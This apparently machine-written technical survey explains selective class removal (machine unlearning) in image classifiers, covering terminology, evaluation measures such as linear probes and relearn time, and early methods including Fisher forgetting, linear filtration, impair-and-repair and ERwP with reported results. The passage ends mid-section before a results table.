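# Selective capability removal in image classifiers: making a model fail on chosen classes and keep the rest

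## Restricted and unrestricted classes in an image classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "truck" or "Persian cat". Selective capability removal means making a classifier fail on some classes, the restricted ones, while it still recognises the rest, the unrestricted ones. "Class-restricted training" can describe any training or editing with that goal, though no single standard method has that name. Much of this work belongs to machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Class unlearning is the case where that data is all the images of a class. Newer work tries to make a class hard for a model to learn later, whether or not the model was ever trained on it.

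A class may be restricted to protect privacy or to prevent misuse, and these aims have rather different requirements. Singh, Mazumder and Karim (2022) describe the privacy case in *Attaining Class-level Forgetting in Pretrained Model using Few Samples*. A request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may oblige the makers of a face recognition system to remove one person from it, perhaps when they have only a few of the original images left. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, worry about misuse of models whose weights, the numbers set by training, are public. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, for instance to guess people's sexual orientation. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable data, and doubt that unlearning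 can fully control what a model is capable of.

### From image to label

A classifier has two parts. The backbone, by far the larger, turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. The output layer turns the features into one score per class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write the whole thing as

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

where x is the image, φ the backbone, φ(x) the features, W a table of weights with one row per class, and b a list of constant offsets. Multiplying the features by a class's row, adding up the products and adding the offset gives that class's score, its logit. The model returns the class with the highest logit.

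The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the model is during training. To compute it, the softmax function first turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is 0.14 if that class has logit 4 and 4.14 if it has logit 0. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in both the output layer and the backbone in small steps that lower the average loss. Many removal methods instead adjust the weights to raise the loss on images of the restricted classes.

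Someone can make the model fail on a class by corrupting that class's row in W and leaving the backbone unchanged, or by altering the backbone until it no longer produces distinctive features for images of that class. Both methods produce wrong labels, so they look the same from the predicted labels alone.

### Training a finished model further

Most people build a classifier by adapting a backbone that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images. Full fine-tuning continues training every weight on the new images. A linear probe freezes the backbone and trains only a new output layer on its features. Parameter-efficient methods fall between the two, updating a small fraction of the weights.

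Deng and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNette, ten easy classes from the ImageNet collection, and adapted it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes through the training images, full fine-tuning reached 84.8% accuracy, while a linear probe, which trains only a new output layer on the frozen backbone, reached 44.5%. A poor result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence about what full fine-tuning would achieve. A model trained from scratch on the same images reached 62.7%, which indicates what someone with enough images can do without the published model.

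Few-shot learning adapts a model using a handful of labelled images per class. A "five-way one-shot" task supplies five classes and one image of each. ProtoNet, a common method, averages the features of each class's example images into a prototype and gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype. In *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*, Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024) chose this setting because it has well-established benchmarks and fine-tuning procedures. They worry more broadly that public backbones let people with harmful aims build a working system from a few training images.

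### R, U and their many names

In this section, R is the set of restricted classes, on which the model should fail, and U is the set of unrestricted classes, on which it should stay accurate. Papers use different terms for these groups. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) refers to data to forget and data to retain, and later unlearning papers mostly do the same. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses "harmful" for a task that a model is "immunized" against before release, so that later training on that task goes badly. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studies classes that a model loses by accident when it is fine-tuned on the others.

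| Work | Year | Name for R | Name for U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golatkar and colleagues | 2019 | data to forget | data to retain |
| Singh and colleagues | 2022 | restricted or excluded classes | remaining or non-excluded classes |
| Deng and colleagues | 2024 | restricted domain | original domain |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2024 | restricted classes | other classes |
| Mai and colleagues | 2024 | absent classes | fine-tuning classes |
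| Zheng and colleagues | 2025 | harmful task | pre-training or primary task |
| Gao and colleagues | 2026 | forget classes | retain classes |

The names aren't perfectly interchangeable. "Forget" implies that the model was once trained on R, while "harmful task" and "restricted domain" do not. Mai and colleagues' notation can also mislead, because their U stands for the absent classes, which are R here.

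### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a classifier has 100 equally common classes and 80% accuracy on each, and someone completely removes its ability to recognize five of them, the restricted classes R. Overall accuracy falls only to 95 × 80% ÷ 100 = 76%, although the model now fails on every image from R. Overall accuracy would also be 76% if accuracy on every class fell from 80% to 76%, but then the removal would have failed. Reporting accuracy separately for R and the unrestricted classes U distinguishes the two cases. In the first, accuracy is 0% on R and 80% on U, while in the second it is 76% on both.

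Accuracy on U can rise when R is removed, because some images that used to receive a restricted label now receive the right one. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Gao and colleagues, a model trained from scratch without three of the ten classes scored 95.37% on the other seven, against 94.00% for the original model. Researchers call a model trained from scratch without R the retrained reference, and treat it as the standard that an unlearning method should match. Retraining usually takes too much computation to be practical, so researchers developed methods that need less.

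### How researchers choose the restricted set

The simplest choice of restricted classes is one or a few of those the model can predict. Golatkar and colleagues give the examples of forgetting the digit 6 and forgetting all the odd digits, and they also allow for forgetting only some of the images in a class. Gao and colleagues remove one or three classes from CIFAR-10 and up to 20 from the larger Tiny-ImageNet.

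The choice of classes in R can change the result. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) searched for the tenth of ImageNet's classes that is hardest to unlearn and found mostly animals and insects, which the model recognised easily. On that set, methods that relabel the forgotten images strayed far from the retrained reference, while methods without relabelling stayed close to it. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found a different problem with classes picked at random. A model retrained without them had features 88% similar to the original's on a standard measure, so a method that barely changes the backbone could appear to match the reference. Picking the classes most similar to those of a later task lowered the similarity and made the test harder.

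R can also be a superclass, a group of related classes, since people who want to block a use seldom want to block only one label. In the few-shot work, Zheng and colleagues restrict groups such as all devices and keep birds and dogs in U. Other researchers use a separate dataset as R. Zheng, Bai and their co-authors keep ImageNet and restrict Stanford Cars, a collection of car models, or Country211. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) adds datasets of dishes and flowers. These datasets are harmless stand-ins for tasks that would be dangerous.

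The difficulty of any of these choices depends chiefly on how close R lies to U in the features. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) identified this entanglement as one of two main sources of difficulty, along with how far the model has memorised the images to forget. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) varied closeness on a scale from zero to one. At zero, the forgotten images all come from one class, and no image of that class remains among the kept ones. As the setting rises, a growing share of the forgotten images comes from all the other classes, until at one the forgotten and kept images are the same sort of mixture. The attainable forgetting and the attainable accuracy on kept data both shrank as the setting rose, and at 0.75 most existing methods missed both goals.

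Whole classes are among the easier things to remove. When the task was to forget "truck", *CoUn* (2025) found that plain fine-tuning on the other classes came close to the retrained reference. This may not hold in general, since Gao and colleagues used the same method and were left with 47.67% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The method relies on the model forgetting the class without being directly trained to, and how much it forgets may well depend on the length and strength of the training.

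Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, show that even "whole class" is a slippery idea. They use CIFAR-100, where the superclass "people" contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and always supply the same images to forget, those of boys and girls. Four tasks follow:

- The model has "boy" and "girl" as labels, and the aim is to forget those two. Standard methods match the retrained reference.
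- The model has the same labels, but the aim is to forget people in general. The other three classes lie too far away in the features to go along, and the forgetting is incomplete.
- The model knows only the label "people", and the aim is to forget boys and girls while keeping the rest. Their features lie so close together that the kept people suffer with the forgotten ones.
- The model knows only "people", and the aim is to forget all of them. Raising the loss on boys and girls now drags the others down too, which here is a help.

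Classes close to a restricted class therefore make removal harder if they belong to U and easier if they belong to R, which is a good reason to expect an entire superclass to be an easier target than one of its members. Zheng and colleagues, working with facial attributes, could hardly obstruct "blond hair" without also obstructing "brown hair". *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) aims to suppress one kind of cat and keep the others, so it measures accuracy on the sibling classes separately. The average over U is not sensitive enough to show damage to a few siblings. In the 100-class example, wiping out four siblings would lower accuracy on the 95 unrestricted classes only from 80% to about 76.6%.

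In the immunization paper, Zheng and colleagues make the same point mathematically for separate datasets. They analyse linear models and compare the directions in which the images of R and of U vary most. If the main directions coincide, in the same order of importance, no backbone can make R slow to learn and U quick to learn at the same time.

### Wrong labels, lost features, slow relearning

Reported success can mean that the model mislabels images from the restricted classes (R), that its features no longer distinguish R, or that it is hard to teach R again. Research has broadly moved in that order, and it's easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence of the next.

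The easiest kind of failure to produce is a wrong label. Golatkar and colleagues describe a hypothetical digit classifier with its output for 9 deleted. It labels every picture of a 9 as a digit from 0 to 8, so its accuracy on 9 is zero. But the backbone is unchanged, and a new output for 9 could use it immediately. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for large general-purpose models between suppressing a capability and removing it.

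A linear probe trained on the features of images from R and U can show whether those features still distinguish R. Gao and colleagues call unlearning at the output "shallow" and unlearning in the features "deep". In one of their tests, a method that gives the forgotten images random labels cut accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class to 0.00%, but a linear probe on the same backbone recovered 92.49%. A probe on the reference model, which was retrained without the class, still reached 77.35%, because features that separate nine kinds of object usually help to recognize a tenth. It therefore makes sense to measure how far a method's probe accuracy lies above the reference's, rather than above zero.

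Resistance to relearning is how well a restriction survives further training. Deng and colleagues tested an earlier method, non-transferable learning, which trains a model to do badly on a restricted dataset. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.3%, about chance for ten classes, but full fine-tuning raised it to 84.4%, nearly the same as for an untouched model after fine-tuning. The untouched model had also scored only 9.3% before fine-tuning, because its ten outputs stood for ImageNette's classes. When the restricted data is a separate dataset, a model mislabels it without any intervention, so only accuracy after fine-tuning is useful for judging the method.

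A linear probe is a mild form of relearning, so the tests overlap. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses an even milder form. It retrains the output layer on images from U alone and checks whether the model can classify the forgotten class again. But feature loss and slow relearning are different outcomes. Full fine-tuning can rebuild features that a removal method has damaged. Conversely, under the linear analysis by Zheng, Bai and their co-authors, a backbone can keep all its information about R but stretch the features so unevenly that gradient descent relearns R very slowly. Longer training or a better optimiser would still recover R.

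## Early methods for making a classifier forget a class, 2019 to 2021

Class unlearning grew out of the more general problem of deleting data from a system that has already learned from it. Cao and Yang (2015) named this problem "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Their motives included privacy and security, since an attacker may have slipped false examples into a malware detector's training data. They also wanted to spare users annoyance. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

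Cao and Yang rewrote a learning algorithm so that it uses the training data only through a few sums. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, uses only counts, such as the number of malicious programs that contain a given feature. To forget one program, the system subtracts one from every count that included it and recomputes the probabilities. This gives exactly the same model as retraining without the program. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took more than a day to retrain but less than a second to update this way. They judged unlearning by its speed and its "completeness", the share of test inputs on which the updated system and a retrained one agree, whether or not they are right.

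Neural networks can't be reduced to a short list of sums, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Removing one image therefore changes every later step. For algorithms of this kind, Cao and Yang suggested continuing training from the old state without the deleted data. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, objected that this comes with no guarantee and fails when an algorithm uses its data as often as a neural network does. A similar method remained in use as a baseline, in which the model is fine-tuned on only the unrestricted classes (U) in the hope that it loses the restricted ones (R).

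Deleting a whole class became a standard test for deep networks partly because it fits requests to remove one person from a face recognition system where each person is a class, the case Baumhauer and colleagues had in mind. It is also easy to score, because accuracy on the deleted class should be 0%. The right accuracy is harder to determine when only part of a class is deleted. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model without 100 images of one class, it still labelled about 81% of those images correctly because it had seen others like them. An unlearning method should then aim for 81%, but nobody knows that figure without retraining.

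### The retrained reference and what it costs

Retraining without R became the ideal because a model that has never seen those images cannot contain anything learned from them. Golatkar and colleagues turned this into a formal condition. Training is partly random, so they compared probability distributions over weights rather than single models. If w stands for the trained weights and S for the "scrubbing" procedure that changes them, the aim is to make

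KL( P(S(w) | R and U) ‖ P(S₀(w) | U) )

as small as possible. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they coincide. The first distribution comes from training on everything and scrubbing, the second from training on U alone, with S₀ adding matching noise. At zero, nobody who inspects the weights can do better than guess whether the model ever saw R.

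Retrained models also differ from one another. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten with different random seeds and compared an eleventh with them. On images of the forgotten class, the average similarity between its features and theirs was 0.800, where 1 would be a perfect match. An unlearned model that scores below 1 may therefore match the reference as closely as another retrained model would.

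Retraining time depends on scale. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, needed about ten minutes to retrain ResNet18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), which used unlearning to remove wrongly labelled images, reports 422 minutes for retraining on 310,000 food photographs and 41 for unlearning. Retraining for seven hours is bearable once, but retraining is much less practical if deletion requests can arrive at any time, a concern of Baumhauer and colleagues, or if the model is far larger than ResNet18.

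The reference model, trained without the forgotten class, is better suited to protecting privacy than to preventing misuse. It fully satisfies a deletion request, but Gao and colleagues and *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) both found that a new probe can still recognise the missing class from the model's features. Someone who wants to restore the capability can build on those features.

### Noise scaled by Fisher information

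Golatkar and colleagues wanted weights that reveal nothing about R and still work on U. Adding enough random noise to every weight would hide the information about R, but it would also ruin performance on U. They therefore minimised the loss on U plus λ times the KL divergence above, where λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

Their derivation starts from an idealised case in which the loss is quadratic, a smooth bowl, and training has reached the bottom. One calculation, a Newton step, then moves the weights to the bottom of the bowl for U alone:

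w − B⁻¹∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on U, and B is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on U curves in each direction. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, so the step is inexact, and noise must be added to mask the error. The best noise is large in directions where the loss on U is flat and small where it curves sharply.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to compute. Golatkar and colleagues replaced it with the Fisher information, keeping one number per weight. That number is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a label, with the labels drawn from the model's own predictions on U. It is large when a small change in the weight would noticeably alter those predictions. The approximation proved too crude for the Newton step, so they dropped the step and kept the noise:

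S(w) = w + (λσ²)^¼ F^(−¼) n

F is the Fisher information, n is a set of standard normal random numbers, and σ² accounts for the distance between the original weights and the retrained ones. A weight with 10,000 times less Fisher information than another receives ten times as much noise. Weights that matter for R but hardly at all for U have low F, so they receive the most noise. In their experiments, Golatkar and colleagues found that a power of −½ worked better than −¼. With −½, the same weight would receive 100 times as much noise as the other. They also tried a "variational" version, which uses optimisation to find the most noise that can be added without raising the loss on U too much.

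Without the Newton step, the method works only if the original and retrained weights are already close together. To keep them close, Golatkar and colleagues first trained the network on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, so that both models started from the same weights. The method does not remove what the network learned from CIFAR-100. It needs either images of U to compute F, or images of R and a Hessian stored when the original training ended.

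They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to 0% for R and to 97.4% for U. On Lacuna-10, the figure for U was 96.7%. On CIFAR-10's test images, which still included the forgotten class, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76.3%, against 78.9% for the retrained reference. Both models get the forgotten class wrong, and it makes up a tenth of those images, so accuracy on U was about 85% for the scrubbed model and 88% for the reference.

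A much cruder method, "hiding", scored better. It replaces R's row in the output layer with random numbers and leaves the backbone unchanged. Its accuracy was 0% on R, 100% on the training images of U and 79.0% on the test images, almost exactly the same as the reference's. The "negative gradient" baseline, which raises the loss on images of R, did about as well. Hiding would have ranked higher on accuracy alone even though it removes nothing from the features, so Golatkar and colleagues needed other evidence.

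After fine-tuning with random labels on R, the network spread its predictions for those images almost evenly over the classes, which a retrained model does not do. Golatkar and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, because trying to hide the class makes it conspicuous. They also computed an upper bound on the information about R left in the weights, which none of the baselines provides. The bound for the CIFAR-10 class was too high to rule out much, averaging about 458,000 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits), compared with less than one nat in a toy problem with a simple linear classifier.

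Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) followed up with *Forgetting Outside the Box*. The paper returned to shifting the weights, using a shift calculated from a linearised version of the network, and then added noise. It also bounded how much an outsider could learn about the forgotten data from each query to the model.

### Filtering the logits

Baumhauer and colleagues set themselves an easier target. They thought it might be out of reach to match the weights of a retrained model, given how little anyone understands of how a network stores knowledge, and settled for matching its outputs. They call this weak unlearning. Their method, linear filtration, changes only the output layer W. To remove class 0 from a model with k classes:

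1. Run some images of every class through the model and average the logits for each class. Put the averages side by side as the columns of a table A.
2. Make a second table, B, by deleting class 0's own logit from every column and replacing what is left of class 0's column with a chosen list of numbers, z.
3. Compute F = BA⁻¹ (a filter, unrelated to the Fisher information) and replace W with FW.

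The filter turns k logits into k − 1. It removes the class 0 entry from the average logits of each kept class, leaves the other entries unchanged, and maps the average logits of class 0 to z. Because the filter merges into W, the owner can delete the old output layer.

The choice of z matters most. Using class 0's remaining logits unchanged is equivalent to deleting its row from W, which Baumhauer and colleagues call the naive method. They expected these logits to be unnaturally low, a sign that the model once had a class that fitted the image better. Their preferred method, "normalisation", raises all the remaining logits by the same amount until their average equals that of the other columns. If the remaining logits are −1 and −3 and the other columns average 4, z becomes 5 and 3. The difference is still 2, so the model still gives the higher score to whichever remaining class the removed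 images most resemble.

To test the outputs, they trained 100 models on all the data and 100 without the class, filtered the first group, and trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart by their logits. This classifier's "advantage" is 0 if it can only guess and 1 if it is always right. For the class "airplane" in CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an advantage of 0.609 after the naive method (right about 80% of the time) and 0.146 after normalisation (about 57%). The improvement was smaller on handwritten digits (0.593 to 0.327) and smaller still when they removed four people from a set of 40 faces (0.467 to 0.381). The method needs few images. Ten per class, including the class to be removed, brought the CIFAR-10 advantage down to 0.193.

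Accuracy on R is necessarily zero because the class no longer has an output. For the other classes, normalisation predicted the same labels as the naive method on CIFAR-10, and both had an accuracy of 69.2%. Filling z with random numbers instead lowered accuracy to 64.8%. The labels match because, for any given image, normalisation adds the same number to all the remaining logits, which changes neither their order nor the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Normalisation therefore has an advantage over cutting out the row only when someone can see the raw logits.

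The method leaves the backbone unchanged, and Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledged that it is shallow. They also showed that a company acting in bad faith could satisfy weak unlearning without deleting anything. It could keep the old model and answer every query with a new one trained without R, which would give the right outputs.

### Error-maximising noise, then repair

Tarun and colleagues did alter the backbone, and they did it without using a single image of R, a condition they call "zero-glance". In place of those images they used artificial ones, made with the help of the trained model. Starting from random pixels N and holding the weights fixed, they adjusted the pixels to minimise

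−L(f(N), r) + λ‖N‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss, f the model, r the restricted class and ‖N‖ the size of the noise. The minus sign makes the pixels move towards whatever the model considers least like class r, and the second term, with λ = 0.1, keeps their values from growing too large.

In the "impair" step, the model trains for one epoch (one pass through the data) on a mixture of these noise images, labelled as r, and real images of U. The learning rate is high, so the weights change sharply, and as the model learns to label the noise as r, they move away from the values that let it recognise the real class. The "repair" step is one more epoch at a lower learning rate on the images of U alone. For CIFAR-10, Tarun and colleagues used 1,000 images of each kept class, a fifth of those available. Later papers call the method UNSIR.

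They tested it with several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and VGGFace-100, a dataset of faces from 100 people. ViT in the table is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet18. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Classes removed | R before | R after | U before | U after | U, retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1 | 81.01 | 0 | 77.86 | 71.06 | 78.32 |
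| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 7 | 77.58 | 0 | 79.36 | 82.86 | 91.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 20 | 82.84 | 0 | 77.88 | 75.38 | 79.73 |
| VGGFace-100, ResNet18 | 1 | 94.00 | 3.00 | 80.63 | 72.79 | 80.42 |
| VGGFace-100, ViT | 20 | 91.30 | 26.00 | 91.52 | 85.21 | 93.70 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the remaining classes (U) was 7.3 points below the retrained model's when one class was removed and 8.5 points below when seven were. Tarun and colleagues observed that repair works better as more classes are removed, and with seven removed, accuracy on U did rise above its starting point. However, telling three classes apart is easier than telling ten apart, and the retrained model gained much more. Faces were harder to forget, especially for the vision transformer, which still recognised a quarter of the images of 20 people it was meant to forget.

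The method's main advantage was speed. The whole procedure took less than four seconds, compared with 617 for retraining and over two hours for Fisher forgetting on the same task. Fisher forgetting also left only 10.85% accuracy on U, about what guessing among nine classes would give, whereas Golatkar and colleagues had measured 97.4% on training images. The most likely reason for the difference is that Tarun and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch. The noise in Fisher forgetting depends on the original and retrained weights being close together, which they may not be without shared pre-training.

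A weakness of impair and repair is its sensitivity to the learning rate. In further tests on one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on the kept classes (U) after repair was 71.47% with an impair rate of 0.01 and 41.07% with a rate of 0.1. With a rate of 0.001, accuracy on the class to be forgotten (R) was still 72.06% after the impair step and fell to 0.80% after the repair step, so ordinary training on a sample of U caused nearly all the forgetting. The specially made noise evidently contributes more at some settings than at others.

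Tarun and colleagues offered no formal guarantee and suggested that future work do without training images. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, describes one such method, GKT, which keeps the error-maximising noise but replaces the real images of U with noise that the model classifies easily.

### Relearning time as a test

A model that quickly relearns a class probably retained most of its information about that class. To test for this, Golatkar and colleagues trained the scrubbed model for another 50 epochs on the full dataset, including the forgotten class, and recorded the first epoch in which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. Baselines such as hiding and negative gradient soon performed perfectly on the class again. Models scrubbed with Fisher or variational noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a model never trained on the class.

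Tarun and colleagues defined relearn time differently, as the number of epochs a model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on R when each epoch uses 500 random training images. Their results for ResNet18 and one CIFAR-10 class were:

| Model | Accuracy on R (%) | Accuracy on U (%) | Relearn time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0 | 78.32 | 77 |
| Fine-tuned on U | 24.55 | 78.11 | 8 |
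| Negative gradient | 7.44 | 66.67 | 54 |
| Impair and repair | 0 | 71.06 | 90 |

The eight epochs for fine-tuning are good evidence that the network still retained the class. The 90 for impair and repair are harder to interpret. The reference never saw the class, so no model can have forgotten it more thoroughly, and a time longer than the reference's 77 epochs may reflect general damage to the network, which the lower accuracy on U also suggests. The order reversed in a test that removed two classes from another network, where impair and repair took 74 epochs and the reference more than 100. Also, because the count stops only when a model regains the original accuracy, a model could relearn most of the class early and still take many epochs to finish.

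Weight distances raise a similar doubt. In the one-class ResNet18 test, the impaired and repaired model's weights were 185 units from the retrained model's, while the original model's were only 82 units away. Tarun and colleagues concluded that many sets of weights can count as having forgotten a class, and that the retrained model should not be the only gold standard. They may be right, but we would also expect a large distance if the network were damaged.

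Impair and repair also proved shallow when Gao and colleagues later tested it. Accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class fell to 0.48%, but a linear probe reached 85.29%, eight points above the retrained reference. When Yong and colleagues tested the same method, it reduced accuracy to 0% on R and 27.55% on U. Tarun and colleagues had seen a similar collapse when they set the impair rate too high.

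## Removing restricted classes with few images, 2022

On CIFAR-10, impair and repair still used 1,000 images of every class it kept. Singh and colleagues considered an owner who has far fewer. Some classes become restricted after training, when only a small sample of the training images remains for both R and U. The owner has to remove the restricted classes from every layer, not just the output, without losing accuracy on U. They call this problem "restricted category removal from model representations with limited data".

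Besides face recognition, they describe two situations where this could happen. In incremental learning, a model learns its classes in batches, and its owner stores only a few examples of the earlier classes. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their images. If the partners later leave, or charge too much to train a new model, the remaining organisation has only its own share of the data.

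What counted as "few" depended on the dataset. The CIFAR-100 experiments used 50 images per class, a tenth of the training set, and the ImageNet experiments used about 65 per class, or 5%. The experiments on CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, used only three per class.

The problem also assumes that the owner may still use images of R. Song, Yang and colleagues dispute this for deletion requests in *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access*. They argue that Article 17(1) of the GDPR, which requires erasure "without undue delay", obliges the owner to delete a person's images before changing the model. If they are right, a method that needs even three images of R could not be used for these requests, though it could still serve an owner who restricts a class for other reasons.

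### Why deleting the output row fails

Deleting a class's row from W, the table of output weights, takes less computation than any other way of restricting the class. Baumhauer and colleagues had used this "naive method" as a baseline, and Singh and colleagues made it the first of their nine.

Deleting the rows of the restricted classes works perfectly by the usual two measures. In ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, deleting the rows of 20 CIFAR-100 classes lowered accuracy on those classes (R) from 70.80% to 0%. Accuracy on the remaining classes (U) rose from 69.88% to 72.44%, because the model could no longer mistake an image of U for one of R.

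An even smaller edit has the same effect. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed no weights and only subtracted a constant from the restricted class's offset in b, which lowers its logit by the same amount for every image. Subtracting 15 for one CIFAR-10 class cut accuracy on R from 93.20% to 0% and raised accuracy on U from 95.53% to 96.14%. They meant this as a warning about the measures, not as a method to use. The edit doesn't change the backbone, and it makes one offset conspicuously low, so anyone who can read the output layer can tell which class the owner wanted to hide.

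### The nearest-prototype test

To show what row deletion leaves behind, Singh and colleagues ignored the output layer and gave each test image the label of the nearest prototype, as ProtoNet does. The prototype of class k is the average of the features of its few available images:

c_k = (1/n_k) Σ φ(x_i)

where n_k is the number of images and φ the backbone. Classes from both R and U have prototypes, so a restricted image can still end up with an unrestricted label. The share of restricted test images that get the right label is the prototype accuracy on R.

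*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which introduced ProtoNet, trains the backbone specifically so that these averages work well. Singh and colleagues used the backbone of an ordinary classifier without this training. Even so, prototype accuracy on R was 68.65% for the original ResNet-56, only about two points below its normal accuracy. Row deletion did not affect prototype accuracy because it left the backbone unchanged. Anyone with 50 images per class could therefore recover nearly all of the capability without any training.

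As with a linear probe, the right target is the retrained reference's score, not zero. The reference scored 45.40% here, while guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. Singh and colleagues attribute this score to general-purpose features, and later evidence supports them. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, a linear probe on a retrained ResNet-18 recognised 75.50% of images from the missing CIFAR-100 classes, compared with 4.61% for a network with random weights. The figure tended to be higher for more accurate models.

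Singh and colleagues first check accuracy on U and reject any method that lowers it much. They then check that accuracy on R is near 0%, and only then compare prototype accuracy with that of the original and the reference. The order matters because a badly damaged network also has low prototype accuracy.

### Finding the weights that matter for R

The paper's own method, ERwP ("Efficient Removal with Preservation"), first looks for the weights that each restricted class depends on most. It later changes only those weights.

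To find the weights relevant to a restricted class, Singh and colleagues converted the available images of that class to greyscale. Greyscale images were not in the original model's training data. They reasoned that a model trained on colour photographs of a class could still learn from grey ones, and that the weights relevant to the class would receive the largest corrections. They averaged the model's predictions over these images, computed the gradient of the loss for every weight, and ranked the weights in each layer by the absolute value of the gradient. They did not update any weights at this stage.

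To decide how far down the ranking to go, they set the top 20% of a layer's weights to zero and measured accuracy on the class. If it stayed high, they doubled the share to 40%, and so on until accuracy was low (below 10% for the largest CIFAR-100 network). They then tried the share halfway back to the previous one. For example, if 20% was too little and 40% was enough, they tried 30% and kept that if accuracy was still low, or 40% if it was not. They ran this search for every layer and every restricted class, restoring all the weights after each search, and pooled the results.

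A check on one randomly chosen CIFAR-100 class supported the ranking. Zeroing highly ranked weights made accuracy on the class collapse, while zeroing low-ranked ones hardly affected it. Vertical flips, rotations and other distortions worked about as well as greyscale, so the choice of alteration seems to matter little, provided the original training did not use it.

The pooled set may not be very selective, however. The procedure takes at least a tenth of each layer for each class, so the set for 20 restricted classes could cover a large part of the network. Singh and colleagues do not report the set's size.

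### The loss and its four terms

Why not simply leave the selected weights at zero? Different classes share weights, and Singh and colleagues found that zeroing them severely damages U. ERwP instead trains them for a few epochs so that they stop serving R and go on serving U. For a batch of S images, it minimises

(1/S) [ −Σ_R ℓ + Σ_U ℓ ] + (β/S) [ Σ_R KD + Σ_U KD ]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and Σ_R and Σ_U are sums over the batch's images of R and of U. KD stands for knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, in this case those of its own original version. The KD term is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, computed from the logits of the unrestricted classes only.

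Before applying softmax, ERwP divides the logits by a temperature of 2, which makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 then give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 instead of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the unlikely classes count for more in the comparison.

Each term has its own job:

- −ℓ on images of R has a minus sign, so minimising it raises the loss on R. It does the removal.
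- ℓ on images of U is ordinary training. It puts the selected weights to use for U and counteracts some of the damage from the first term, but with so few images it would lead to overfitting if it had to protect U alone.
- KD on images of U limits that overfitting. An image's label supplies only the right answer, whereas the original model's probabilities also indicate how much the image resembles each of the other unrestricted classes.
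- KD on images of R protects unrestricted classes that look like restricted ones. If the model is to forget wolves and keep dogs, a picture of a wolf should still get the same logits for the dog classes as before, although its wolf logit falls.

The weight β was 10 for CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, 200 for the two ResNets on ImageNet, and 400 for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. Results were not very sensitive to β. For β from 8 to 12 on CIFAR-100, accuracy on U stayed between 66.03% and 66.84%, and accuracy on R was always 0%.

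No term in this loss refers to the features. Lowering the offset of each restricted class would satisfy it completely. The loss on R would rise without limit, the loss on U would fall slightly, and both distillation terms would be zero because the logits of U would not change. ERwP does more than this only because it updates the weights in every layer, so the backbone changes along with the output. How much information about the restricted classes is removed from the features therefore has to be measured, and could well depend on the learning rate and on when training stops.

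### Results

The restricted classes were the last 20 on the list for CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, and the last 100 for ImageNet. ERwP trained for ten epochs on each dataset. The first table compares ERwP with several of the baselines on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

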